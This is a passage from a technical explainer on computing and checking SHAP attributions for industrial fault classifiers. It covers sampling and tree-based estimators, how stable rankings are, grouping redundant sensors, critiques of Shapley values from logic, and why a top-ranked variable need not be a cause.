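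Assuming that the errors are independent is also optimistic. In the three-sensor example, temperature contributes 2 whenever vibration contributes 3, and 4 whenever vibration contributes 1. Their errors are therefore equal and opposite, which doubles the variance of the difference, so the same precision would take 10,000 orders instead of 5,000. Ranking variables that interact strongly against each other takes more orders than the formula gives.

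Averaging over many cases does not remove sampling error from a global ranking, because the ranking uses absolute values. After 100 orders, the standard error of a single attribution is 0.05. A variable whose true attribution is zero in every case, but whose contributions vary with the order, would then have a mean absolute attribution of about 0.04. Using more orders per case reduces this figure, but explaining more cases does not.

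Running every order forwards and then backwards improves the estimates with little extra computation. In the earlier example, adding the variables in the order T, V, P gives T, V and P contributions of 2, 3 and 0, and the reverse order gives them 4, 1 and 0. The averages are 3, 2 and 0, which are the exact attributions. According to *Shapley Values*, such pairs always give exact attributions when no interaction involves more than two variables. Real classifiers usually have some larger interactions, so some sampling error remains.

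### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP gets to the same values by regression. It looks for one number per variable such that the numbers of any group of known variables add up as nearly as possible to that group's gain:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables. The solution must also satisfy $\sum_i\phi_i=v(D)-v(\emptyset)$. With these weights and all the groups included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

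The three-sensor example shows why. All six weights are 1/6. Once the sum is fixed at 5, the terms that involve temperature pull its attribution towards 2, the gain with temperature alone, and towards 4, the loss when only temperature is missing, and the best compromise is 3.

For hundreds of variables, KernelSHAP samples groups and solves the smaller regression. It uses each evaluation efficiently because one group's gain gives information about all the variables, whereas one step in a permutation gives information about only one. KernelSHAP samples groups in proportion to $w$, which favours very small and very large groups. With 590 variables, about 14% of the sampled groups contain either one variable or all but one.

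*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes two refinements in the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP. It avoids drawing the same group of variables twice, and it pairs every group it draws with its complement, the group of all the other variables. In Musco and Witter's tests of their own estimator, pairing reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more. *PolySHAP* (2026) helps explain the improvement by proving that KernelSHAP with pairing gives the same attributions as a larger regression that includes a term for every pair of variables.

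### TreeSHAP

Decision trees allow exact attributions with any number of columns. The log-odds score of a boosted classifier is a sum over trees, so by additivity its attributions are the sums of those for the single trees. Each tree is a sum over its leaves, since a case ends in one leaf and receives that leaf's value. A leaf at depth 6 depends on at most six variables, and the others are null players for it.

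Take one leaf with value $w$ and one background row. Let $a$ be the number of variables for which only the explained case passes the tests on the path to the leaf, and $c$ the number for which only the background row passes. If both fail on some variable, the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise a mixed row reaches it only when all $a$ variables are known and all $c$ are absent. The leaf's contribution to the attribution is then

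$$w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,c!}{(a+c)!}\ \text{ for each of the } a \text{ variables},\qquad -w\,\frac{a!\,(c-1)!}{(a+c)!}\ \text{ for each of the } c.$$

Suppose a leaf with value 6 requires high temperature and high vibration, and today's machine has both. When the machine is compared with a background row that has neither, each variable gets 3 from this leaf. When it is compared with a row that has high vibration but not high temperature, temperature gets all 6. Averaging these contributions over the background rows gives the exact marginal attribution.

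A direct calculation repeats this for every pairing of an explained case with a background row. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) avoids the repetition by counting how many background rows pass and fail the same tests. Computation then grows with the number of cases plus the number of background rows, instead of their product.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) distinguishes this background version from the path-dependent version, which was the original TreeSHAP algorithm and needs no background data. When a split uses an absent variable, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. The number of steps per case is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth, and does not depend on the number of columns. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, it takes about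 1.2 million elementary steps per case.

Recent implementations are faster still. On a workstation graphics card, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) took 0.41 milliseconds to explain one case for a tree with 256 leaves, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for XGBoost's built-in method and 2.4 milliseconds for the SHAP library's. All three computed the path-dependent version of Shapley values.

Path-dependent attributions are fast to compute, but they can depend on the order of the splits. Suppose that half of a plant's machines run hot, and that 80% of the hot machines and 10% of the cool ones vibrate. A tree gives a score of 10 to machines that are hot and vibrate and 0 to all others. It can test either temperature or vibration first, and the scores are identical either way. A machine that is hot and vibrates scores 6 points above the average of 4, and its attributions under each order are as follows.

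| Method | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, temperature tested first | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Path-dependent, vibration tested first | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Marginal, either tree | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Conditional, either tree | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The path-dependent version therefore gives opposite rankings for two trees that agree on every possible input, and its attributions match neither the marginal nor the conditional ones here. A large ensemble contains both kinds of tree and may average out some of the difference, but this is not guaranteed. Questions about a failed sensor require marginal attributions, and therefore the background version, but SHAP's tree explainer uses the path-dependent version when the analyst supplies no background data.

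The argument from additivity also depends on the output scale. A boosted classifier's log-odds are a sum over its trees, but its probability is not, so the argument does not apply to the probability. A random forest that averages its trees' probabilities does not have this problem.

### When exact computation is possible

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), by Van den Broeck and colleagues, shows that the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on both the model and the assumed distribution of the data. Its central result, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) summarises it, is that when the variables are independent, computing the attributions is as hard as computing the model's expected score with some variables fixed. For a single tree, this expected score is easy to compute by summing the leaf values weighted by their probabilities,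 so the attributions are also easy to compute.

Exact conditional attribution is intractable for some distributions with dependent variables, even when the model is a linear or logistic regression. It is also #P-hard when the recorded data themselves are used as the distribution. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

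The fast background version of TreeSHAP is consistent with this, because marginal attribution splits into separate comparisons with each background row, and each comparison is easy to compute for a tree. Conditional attribution requires finding which rows agree with each possible group of known readings. With hundreds of sensors, it therefore has to be approximated, whatever the classifier.

Sampling does not avoid the problem completely either. Musco and Witter point out that guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed percentage of the true value is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every value function. The guarantees for practical estimators therefore include a term for how complicated the value function is.

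### Newer estimators and their measured errors

Leverage SHAP, Musco and Witter's method, changes how KernelSHAP chooses its groups. It makes every group size equally likely, so with 590 variables, groups with exactly one known or one absent variable make up about 0.3% of the draws instead of 14%, before the sampler excludes repeats. The number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. But the error bound for the attributions gets worse when a sum of separate contributions fits the value function badly, as it does when interactions are strong.

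Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use additivity differently, to correct the Shapley values of a simpler model. They fit this model, such as an ensemble of trees, to sampled values of the value function and compute its Shapley values exactly. They then use sampling to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the value function and the model, and add the two results. The error is small when the model fits well, and the correction still moves the estimate towards the right answer when it fits poorly. To avoid systematic error, they train the model on nine tenths of the sample and compute the correction on the remaining tenth, in rotation.

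*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) introduces OddSHAP, which uses the fact that Shapley values depend only on half the difference between each group's value and its complement's. Everything else cancels, which also explains why pairing works so well. OddSHAP uses a tree ensemble to find the interactions that matter to this difference, then fits a regression with only those terms. With fewer than ten evaluations per variable, which for SECOM means fewer than 5,900 in total, it returns the tree ensemble's Shapley values instead.

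All three studies include the Communities and Crime data, which have 101 variables. The table gives the squared errors, which can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Study and evaluations per variable | Permutation | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Regression-adjusted | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musco and Witter, 10 | – | 0.023 | 0.014 | – | – |
| Witter and colleagues, 40 | 0.00010 | 0.000092 | 0.000065 | 0.000026 | – |
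| Fumagalli and colleagues, about 110 | 2.7 | – | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The upper two rows give squared errors divided by the squared length of the attribution vector. An error of 0.014 means the estimates were off by about 12% of the vector's length, and 0.000026 means about 0.5%. The bottom row uses the squared units of the model's output, which is why its numbers are so much larger.

The methods rank in the same order in both studies, but the size of the errors in one study does not predict their size in the other. Leverage SHAP's error is more than 200 times smaller in Witter and colleagues' test than in Musco and Witter's. Witter and colleagues' test used four times as many evaluations, which would normally reduce the error only by a factor of about four. The rest of the difference is presumably because the studies explained different models, a random forest in one and boosted trees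 in the other.

The tests in the table probably also overstate how well the methods that fit trees perform. At this size, researchers can get exact values for comparison only from tree-based classifiers, which a tree ensemble imitates well. Good results on these classifiers may not carry over to other models. For example, Fumagalli and colleagues evaluated a fixed sampling design that ignores interactions among five or more variables. With similar numbers of evaluations, it beat OddSHAP and the other sampling methods on four of the tree-based models, but it did worse than plain permutation sampling on two neural networks with 14 and 16 inputs.

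A still newer method, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), chooses its groups as it goes along. It fits a statistical model to the values seen so far, then evaluates the pair of groups that should most reduce the uncertainty about the attributions. Across the 14 problems with the full range of budgets, from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, it had the lowest average error at every budget and sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP. Selecting the groups takes about a quarter of an hour for 8,192 evaluations on the larger problems. ShapleyOG was worthwhile when one evaluation took a tenth of a second or more, but at a hundredth of a second OddSHAP reached the same accuracy sooner. A classifier that runs in ten microseconds needs only a millisecond for an evaluation with 100 background rows, so most factory classifiers would gain little from ShapleyOG.

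None of this evidence quite reaches the size of SECOM. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) tests another estimator on models with 30, 79 and 101 inputs, and Rundel and colleagues compare estimators on models with up to 111. Rundel and colleagues also ran ShapleyOG once with 1,024 variables, mainly to measure computing time, and leave open whether its accuracy advantage holds for very large numbers of variables.

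### Neural networks and learned explainers

Attribution methods for neural networks can use gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in each input, instead of counting leaves. DeepSHAP passes differences from a reference case back through the network layer by layer, and GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the case and reference cases. Both take much less computation than sampling groups, but they are approximations, and more computation does not necessarily correct their errors.

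For the score $x_1x_2^2$, with both inputs at 1 and a reference case where both are 0, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. Averaging gradients along the line between the two cases gives 1/3 and 2/3 instead, and using more points does not remove the difference.

A learned explainer does most of the computation once, during training, instead of repeating it for every case. FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2022) trains a second neural network to output all the attributions for a case in one pass. The training minimises KernelSHAP's weighted error over many cases and random groups of inputs, so it doesn't require the true attributions beforehand. Explaining another part then takes about as long as classifying it, which suits a production line.

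Rare faults are a likely weak point for the explainer. Of 100,000 parts drawn at random from the Bosch file, only about 580 would be failures, so the explainer would be trained mostly on good parts. Its attributions may therefore be least accurate for the alarms that engineers most want explained, and an average error over all parts would not reveal this problem.

### Choosing a method and checking it

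For a linear log-odds score, the formula $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ gives the marginal attributions directly. For a tree ensemble, the background version of TreeSHAP is exact and fast, so there is little reason to sample. For a neural network or any other classifier, permutation sampling in both directions is a good starting point because its error is easy to calculate. Leverage SHAP, regression-adjusted sampling or OddSHAP will probably be more accurate with the same number of evaluations. A learned explainer makes sense when the plant needs explanations for thousands of parts, provided that somebody checks a sample of its attributions, including many for faults, against those of a slower method.

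Analysts usually check that the attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score. They should do so, because a mismatch reveals errors such as mixing log-odds with probabilities or using the wrong background. But passing the check is weak evidence that the individual attributions are accurate, since dividing the difference equally among all 590 variables would also pass. In permutation sampling, the contributions within any single order already add up to the difference, so the check passes however few orders are sampled. KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP impose the sum as a condition, so their estimates pass too.

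Repeating the calculation with new random orders or groups is more informative than checking that the attributions add up. If ten runs give a variable attributions between 0.1 and 0.5, its rank is uncertain, even if the attributions in each run add up exactly. These repeats do not measure the variation from retraining the classifier, and they cannot detect an error that is the same in every run. For example, the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP gives identical results on every run for a given tree, whichever variable that tree tests first.

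To find errors of that kind, the analyst needs a model with known attributions. The analyst can train a classifier of the same type on only 12 variables, which form 4,096 groups. With 100 background rows, exact enumeration then takes about 410,000 runs, and the sampling estimates should match the exact values within their sampling error. To test at full size, the analyst can train a tree ensemble on all 590 variables, compute its exact attributions with the background version of TreeSHAP, and run the sampling method on the same ensemble with the planned budget. If the real classifier is a neural network, the analyst needs both tests, because the small one cannot show how the error grows with hundreds of variables and the large one may miss interactions that trees do not have.

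## Ranking the variables and checking that the ranking is stable

Even exact attributions can produce a misleading ranking. In the earlier example, a pressure sensor mattered on only ten machines in a thousand, and averaging over all the machines hid it. The effect is large at real fault rates. In the Bosch file, a variable that affects only the scores of failed parts would need an average attribution of about 17 in log-odds on those parts to rank equally with one that moves every part's score by 0.1. In SECOM, where about one unit in fifteen fails, such a variable would need about 1.5.

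Averaging over only the failed parts helps, but parts fail for different reasons. If one defect accounts for five of SECOM's 104 failures, the variable that reveals it still matters in less than 5% of the cases averaged. Analysts can look for such variables by counting how often each one ranks first in the explanations of individual alarms. This count ignores the size of the attributions, so they should report it alongside the average.

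### Sensors that share credit

Suppose a classifier reads eight copies of a temperature signal and one pressure sensor. Each temperature column has a mean absolute attribution of 0.1 and pressure has 0.2, so pressure ranks first. But the eight copies always push the score in the same direction, so together they move it by 0.8 on average, four times as much as pressure. An engineer who worked down the ranking would therefore wrongly start with the pressure system.

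Ranking groups of variables avoids this, and there are at least three ways to calculate a group's attribution. An analyst can add up the members' mean absolute attributions, or add the members' signed attributions within each case and then average the absolute values of those sums across cases. The analyst can also treat the group as one player, so that the value function adds or removes all its members together. The table compares these methods on four invented groups. In the first three groups, the variables' effects add up.

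| Group | Sum of mean absolute attributions | Mean absolute value of the group sum | Group as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight temperature copies, 0.1 each, same direction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two thermometers, 0.5 each, opposite directions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifty weak variables, 0.02 each, unrelated directions | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Two thermometers that add 6, but only together with pressure | 4 | 4 | 3 |

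The first method favours large groups, because fifty small attributions add up even when they mostly cancel in each case. It also gives 1.0 to the two opposed thermometers. A classifier that uses only the difference between their readings would produce such attributions whenever both read equally high, even though together they don't change the score.

In the last row, each of the three sensors gets 2 as a separate player, so the two thermometers get 4 in total. If the thermometers count as one player, they get 3 and the pressure sensor gets 3. Both answers are valid, but the first depends on how many thermometers the plant has.

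Treating the group as one player has other advantages for redundant sensors. In the bearing example, adding a third copy of the reading cut the original pair's conditional share from 5 to 3.33, but when all the copies are grouped as one player, they get 5 together however many there are. The software also takes the whole group's substitute readings from the same background row, which prevents impossible combinations within the group. With 15 groups, there are only 32,768 subsets, few enough to enumerate in full. However, the result doesn't show which member of the group the classifier uses.

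Analysts can group variables by the plant's layout, such as all sensors at one station, or by their correlations in the training data. They should define the groups before looking at the attributions, since otherwise they can raise almost any system's rank by changing which variables it includes. *Explainable artificial intelligence for enhancing system understanding and interpretability*, which analyses vehicle crash simulations, follows the engineering structure by combining the variables that describe one system into "System SHAP values".

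### From data points to phases of a crimp

Grouping is almost unavoidable when the variables are successive points on a curve. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, studied crimping, which presses a metal terminal around a stranded wire to make an electrical connection without solder. Measuring the pull-out force destroys the crimp, so factories record the force on the press during every stroke and look for faults in the resulting curve. The researchers recorded 1,617 curves, some from crimps they had deliberately made with missing strands or trapped insulation. Their classifier was 95.9% accurate.

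SHAP's standard bar chart was of little use for these curves. The nine highest-ranked points had values of 0.01 to 0.02 each, while the other 491 points together had 0.66, so the top nine held at most about a fifth of the total. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that no single point was critical, but that stretches of the curve, such as points 110 to 120, might be.

A crimp has four physical phases. The terminal's flanks first touch the tool and centre themselves, then roll in around the wire. The tool then compresses the flanks and strands together, and the joint springs back as the tool lifts. Conventional monitors compare areas under parts of the curve with a reference, so operators are used to seeing which part of the stroke went wrong. Hofmann and colleagues' system shows them something similar by mapping the attributions onto curve features that operators can interpret.

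The researchers tested the attributions by perturbing the inputs and by asking experts to assess the pictures, and they report favourable results from both. However, the researchers had made the faults themselves and knew what each one should look like, so the study provides less evidence about unfamiliar faults. The grouping method also matters, because adding up absolute values tends to make a phase with 200 points look more important than one with 20.

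### Which output the ranking explains

The ranking of the inputs can depend on which output the analyst explains. In CLAIRE, a neural network called an encoder compresses the SECOM readings into 64 numbers, called latent dimensions, and a separate classifier predicts pass or fail from them. Ghahramani and Zhou ran SHAP on the encoder alone, so their attributions measure how much each sensor affects the latent dimensions.

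| Output explained | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|
| Latent dimension 0 | 13, 5, 4 |
| Latent dimension 5 | 13, 5, 61 |
| Latent dimension 10 | 13, 24, 15 |
| Latent dimension 15 | 13, 12, 88, 80 |
| Average over all 64 | 13, 5, 24 |

Variable 13 leads every list, but the rest of the list changes with the dimension. The average weights all 64 dimensions equally, whether or not the classifier uses them. For example, an encoder might have two latent dimensions, $10x_1$ and $x_2$, and be followed by a classifier that uses only the second. If the two inputs vary equally, the encoder's ranking puts $x_1$ far above $x_2$, although $x_1$ has no effect on the prediction.

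Ghahramani and Zhou also looked for variables with higher attributions in failed units than in good ones, and found variables 13, 24 and 12. Variable 5, second in the overall ranking, is not among them. This result is hard to interpret because their description of the data codes success as 1, while this analysis treats class 1 as failure. The sign is also ambiguous, because a positive attribution means a higher latent value, which could push the classifier towards either class. Nobody can test their claim that these variables are the true root causes of the faults, because the production line is known only from an anonymised file.

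The analyst can solve this problem by treating the encoder and the classifier as a single function from raw readings to failure score and explaining that score.

### Repeating the calculation with new data and new models

A ranking can change for several reasons, and varying one thing at a time helps to separate them. The check that takes the least effort is to rerun the estimator with a new random seed, which shows the sampling error discussed in the previous section. Exact methods such as the background version of TreeSHAP don't need this check.

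The next check keeps the same classifier but resamples the data used to explain it. An analyst can draw new samples of the same size from the recorded cases, with repeats allowed, and recompute the ranking for each. For the defect behind five of SECOM's 104 failures, the number of affected units per sample has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The corresponding variable's average attribution over failed units therefore varies by over 40%, even if every attribution is exact. Five cases are too few to rank the variable precisely, though the variable may still be the right explanation for all five. When readings come in batches, the analyst should resample whole batches, because neighbouring rows are too similar to count as separate evidence.

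Retraining the classifier with a new seed or a new training sample usually changes the ranking more. A lasso might put all the weight on one of the eight temperature copies and select a different copy next time. A copy's attribution can then jump between 0.8 and 0, while the group's stays at 0.8 and pressure's at 0.2. If single variables change rank a lot but their groups do not, redundancy is the likely reason. Twenty retrained models are enough to give each variable or group a range of ranks, which is much more informative than a single rank.

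Retraining the same kind of model may miss other, equally good ways to make the predictions. In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of model for prospect risking, which estimates whether drilling a site will find oil or gas. Their data came from drilled prospects and included experts' scores for patterns in the seismic data. They trained four classifiers and counted how often SHAP ranked each variable in the top five across 101 test prospects.

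| Classifier | Test accuracy | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.3% | 0 | 6 | 0 | 84 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.3% | 27 | 71 | 84 | 91 |
| Random forest | 75.3% | 0 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| Weighted vote of the three | 73.3% | 15 | 65 | 84 | 92 |

The counts imply about 30 variables, so the average variable would reach the top five in about 17 prospects. Variable 4 reaches it far more often than that with every classifier. Variable 3 reaches the top five in 84 prospects with naive Bayes and in none with logistic regression, although the two models are equally accurate. Variables 1 to 4 are among seven "high-level" variables that may partly summarise the others, so logistic regression could be using the same information from the more detailed scores.

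Both rankings can correctly describe their own models, but the difference between them becomes a problem when somebody treats one as a fact about oil fields or a factory. An engineer with these results could reasonably call variable 4 important for predicting the outcome, but should mention variable 3 only together with the classifier that relies on it.

### When explanation methods disagree

Rankings also differ between explanation methods applied to the same model. For the random forest, SHAP ranks variable 4 first in 55 prospects and variable 3 first in 20, while LIME ranks variable 4 first in 25 and variable 3 first in 48. This is known as the disagreement problem, after a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues. Chowdhury and colleagues cite that study among earlier work that raised doubts about the reliability of such methods.

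Chowdhury and colleagues propose two scores for comparing the methods. A variable's necessity is the share of trials in which changing that variable alone changes the predicted class. Its sufficiency is the share of cases from the other class that switch class when the variable is set to its value in the case being explained. They expected a good explanation to rank the variable with the highest necessity and sufficiency first, but SHAP and LIME sometimes ranked variables in a different order.

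This is useful information about the model, but it doesn't show which method is right. If either of two sensors can keep an alarm on, changing only one never turns it off, so both have zero necessity even though together they fully account for the alarm. The scores are also computed by changing one variable at a time as if it were independent of the others, which is rarely true of sensors on the same machine.

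### Random variables and removed variables

A classifier trained on hundreds of inputs and few examples of faults will pick up some patterns that are pure chance. Across SECOM's 1,567 units, a random column's correlation with the outcome would typically be within about 0.025 of zero, but the strongest correlation among 590 random columns would be around 0.08. Analysts can measure how much credit random columns receive by adding some to the data, retraining the classifier, and recomputing the attributions. Shuffled copies of real columns work well because they have the same spread of values as the originals but no relation to the outcome.

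Adding more random columns makes the test stricter. If a real variable is pure noise, its chance of outranking all $K$ similar random columns is $1/(K+1)$. Of 590 useless variables, about 12 would pass with 50 random columns, but only about one would pass with a shuffled copy of every column. A sensor that merely correlates with the relevant one will also pass easily, so passing does not show why a variable predicts the outcome.

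The last check is to remove the top-ranked variables and retrain. If the new classifier catches fewer faults, the removed variables had information that the others lacked. If it does just as well, the remaining variables can replace them, though the original classifier may still have depended on them heavily. Redundant sensors have to be removed together, because losing one of eight copies of a temperature reading will hardly affect the classifier's performance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen variables gives a baseline.

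The small number of faults limits this check too. If the test set contains a third of SECOM's failures, or about 35, a classifier that catches 59% of them has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A drop of a few points after removing the top variables could easily be due to chance, so the analyst should repeat the comparison over several splits of the data.

### A relevant variable with an attribution of zero

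Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (explainable AI) that even an exact and perfectly repeatable attribution can mislead. They use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of variables is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other variables take. A variable is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

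Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a counterexample with only two on-off inputs. They could represent a valve and a pressure switch, with these scores:

| | Pressure low | Pressure high |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closed | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Valve open | 1 | 1 |

All four combinations are equally likely, so the average score is 0.75. A machine with an open valve and high pressure scores 1. Knowing only that the valve is open gives an expected score of 1, a gain of 0.25 over the average. Knowing only that the pressure is high gives 1.25, a gain of 0.5. Knowing both gives a gain of 0.25.

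If the valve comes first, it adds 0.25. If it comes second, it reduces the gain from 0.5 to 0.25, a contribution of −0.25. Its attribution is the average, zero. Pressure adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.25. The valve therefore ranks last, even though it is the only relevant variable by the logical definition, since the score is 1 at either pressure once the valve is open.

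Comparing the machine with one reference case at a time shows why the valve's attribution is zero. The valve gets 0.5 when the reference has a closed valve and low pressure, −0.5 when it has a closed valve and high pressure, and 0 when its valve is open. The marginal attribution averages these values, which hides two real effects that cancel out.

Huang and Marques-Silva's examples include a classifier with three on-off inputs and four classes, numbered 0 to 3. It predicts class 1 whenever the first input is on. For a case with only the first input on, the attributions are about −0.04, −0.17 and −0.29, so the two irrelevant inputs outrank the relevant one in magnitude. One objection to this example is that class numbers are only labels, and renumbering them would change the attributions.

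The objection doesn't apply to classifiers whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for every even number of inputs from four upwards, there is such a classifier in which a relevant variable has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant variable can even have the largest attribution. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with the same defect, so the problem doesn't require abrupt jumps in the score.

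### Replies to the counterexamples

The most obvious reply is that the two measures measure different things. An attribution explains the difference from the average score, and pressure does affect that average, through the machines with closed valves. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and argue that a variable with no influence on a prediction should have no importance for it, and that decision-makers will otherwise be misled. They also prove that a minimal set of changes that alters the predicted class never includes a change to an irrelevant variable.

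Their argument is convincing against the common practice of reading attributions as a list of the sensors that a particular alarm depends on. Here the pressure switch would top that list, even though changing it would not affect the alarm. The argument is less convincing against global rankings. Averaged over the four combinations, the absolute attributions are 0.5 for pressure and 0.25 for the valve, so both variables stay in the ranking. An engineer can also detect the problem in a single explanation by changing the sensor's reading and running the classifier again.

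Other defenders of SHAP, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledge its limitations but cite its demonstrated effectiveness, its role in discoveries and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that checks by domain experts are error-prone for complex models. This is fair, but their proofs show only that misleading cases exist, not how often they occur in a trained fault classifier.

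### A different value function

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of value function. The Shapley formula itself can therefore stay, and the proposed replacement is

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the two-input example, the valve alone guarantees the score and pressure alone does not, so the valve gets 1 and pressure gets 0. For a classifier, this version explains the predicted class, including the effect of the threshold, whereas ordinary attributions explain only the score. But it does not show how far the score is from the threshold. For a numerical score, the analyst has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

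*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple modification of the SHAP software along similar lines. Létoffé and colleagues describe a separate program, nuSHAP, which estimates the new attributions by permutation sampling. For complex models, where checking every possible input would take too long, nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on a sample of cases.

The five top-ranked variables from SHAP and nuSHAP were compared on eleven datasets, with an overlap measure that gives most weight to the first rank. With the settings used, identical lists score 0.97, and lists with only the first variable in common score 0.69. Swapping the first two variables in otherwise identical lists lowers the score to 0.47, so near-ties at the top can make two similar rankings look very different.

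The average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees, the kind of model that many factories use, and zero for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. The two decision trees had averages of 0.84 and about 0.70, so Létoffé and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs. Some overlap is inevitable for the first tree, whose dataset has only four variables, but random orders would average about 0.4. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better, because nuSHAP satisfies the logical definition of relevance by design.

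With hundreds of continuous sensors, the replacement has the same weakness as conditional attribution. If no other recorded row exactly matches today's reading on any sensor, every sensor counts as sufficient alone and all of them get equal attributions. SHAP's artificial rows, which the comparison used, supply matching cases but bring back combinations of readings that the plant never produces.

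## Judging whether a top-ranked variable is a cause

Suppose the checks so far have shown that the attributions are accurate, that retraining hardly changes them, and that the classifier gets worse without the top variables. The engineer will probably want to act on the ranking by adjusting a setting or repairing whatever is near the top-ranked sensor. Before doing so, the engineer needs to ask separately whether the classifier uses the variable, whether the variable predicts the outcome, and whether changing the variable in the plant would change the outcome.

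SHAP describes how a classifier uses its variables. The calculation needs a classifier, a case and some background data, but not the recorded outcomes, so even a classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels gets a full set of attributions. SHAP therefore gives only indirect evidence about prediction, which depends on how well the classifier performs. If it does well on new cases, the variables it uses must together predict the outcome, although some of them may not do so individually. The calculation doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed the plant, and Bertossi and colleagues state that SHAP scores have no causal meaning.

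| Variable | Does the classifier use it? | Does it predict the outcome by itself? | Would changing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling valve that a controller opens when the water is warm | Yes | Yes | Yes, but closing it makes matters worse |
| Air temperature, used to correct a machine's temperature | Yes | No | No |
| Second sensor on a bearing, which the classifier ignores | No | Yes | No |
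| Wear of a cutting tool, which no sensor records | No | It would | Yes |

Marginal attribution gives credit only to the valve and the air temperature. The worn tool is the only one of the four that an engineer should fix, but it cannot appear in the ranking.

### A fault that shows up in the valve

In a simplified example, a reactor produces heat at a steady rate and cooling water carries it away. The heat removed is proportional to the opening of the cooling-water valve times the difference between the reactor's temperature and the water's. Normally the valve is 40% open, the water enters at 20 °C and the reactor stays at its set point of 120 °C.

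Now the water warms to 40 °C. The temperature difference falls from 100 to 80 degrees, so the controller opens the valve to 50% to remove the same amount of heat. The reactor stays at 120 °C.

A classifier trained on past episodes of warm water could learn the log-odds score $u-45$, where $u$ is the valve opening in percent. The score is −5 in normal operation (a probability of about 0.7%) and 5 during the fault (about 99.3%). Attributions of 10 to the valve and 0 to the reactor temperature, measured against normal operation, accurately describe this classifier, which could not learn from a temperature reading that never changes.

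But an operator who mistook the valve for the cause and closed it to 40% would do damage by overheating the reactor. The heat balance would again need a difference of 100 degrees between the reactor and the water, so with water at 40 °C the reactor would heat up to 140 °C. The score would return to −5, and the alarm would stop despite the overheating. Many reactions also speed up as they get hotter, which would push the temperature higher than this calculation suggests.

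The right response is to cool the water, but no sensor in this plant records its temperature. The example is fairly realistic, because a control loop keeps one variable steady by adjusting another, so the evidence of a disturbance appears in the variable being adjusted. In a plant with many such loops, valve positions and pump speeds are therefore likely to rank high.

### A variable that only removes a disturbance

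In the valve example, the top-ranked variable at least predicts the fault. A classifier can also depend heavily on a variable that has no statistical relation to the outcome. Suppose a machine fails when it produces too much heat of its own. Its temperature sensor reads $x_1=s+d$, where $s$ is the machine's own heating and $d$ is the temperature of the surrounding air, and a second sensor reads the air temperature, $x_2=d$. The best score is

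$$f=x_1-x_2=s .$$

The air temperature is independent of $s$ and therefore of the outcome, but the classifier needs it to correct the machine's reading. Such a variable is called a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pair of equations and points out that the weights, 1 and −1, make both inputs look equally important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need age to interpret the reading.

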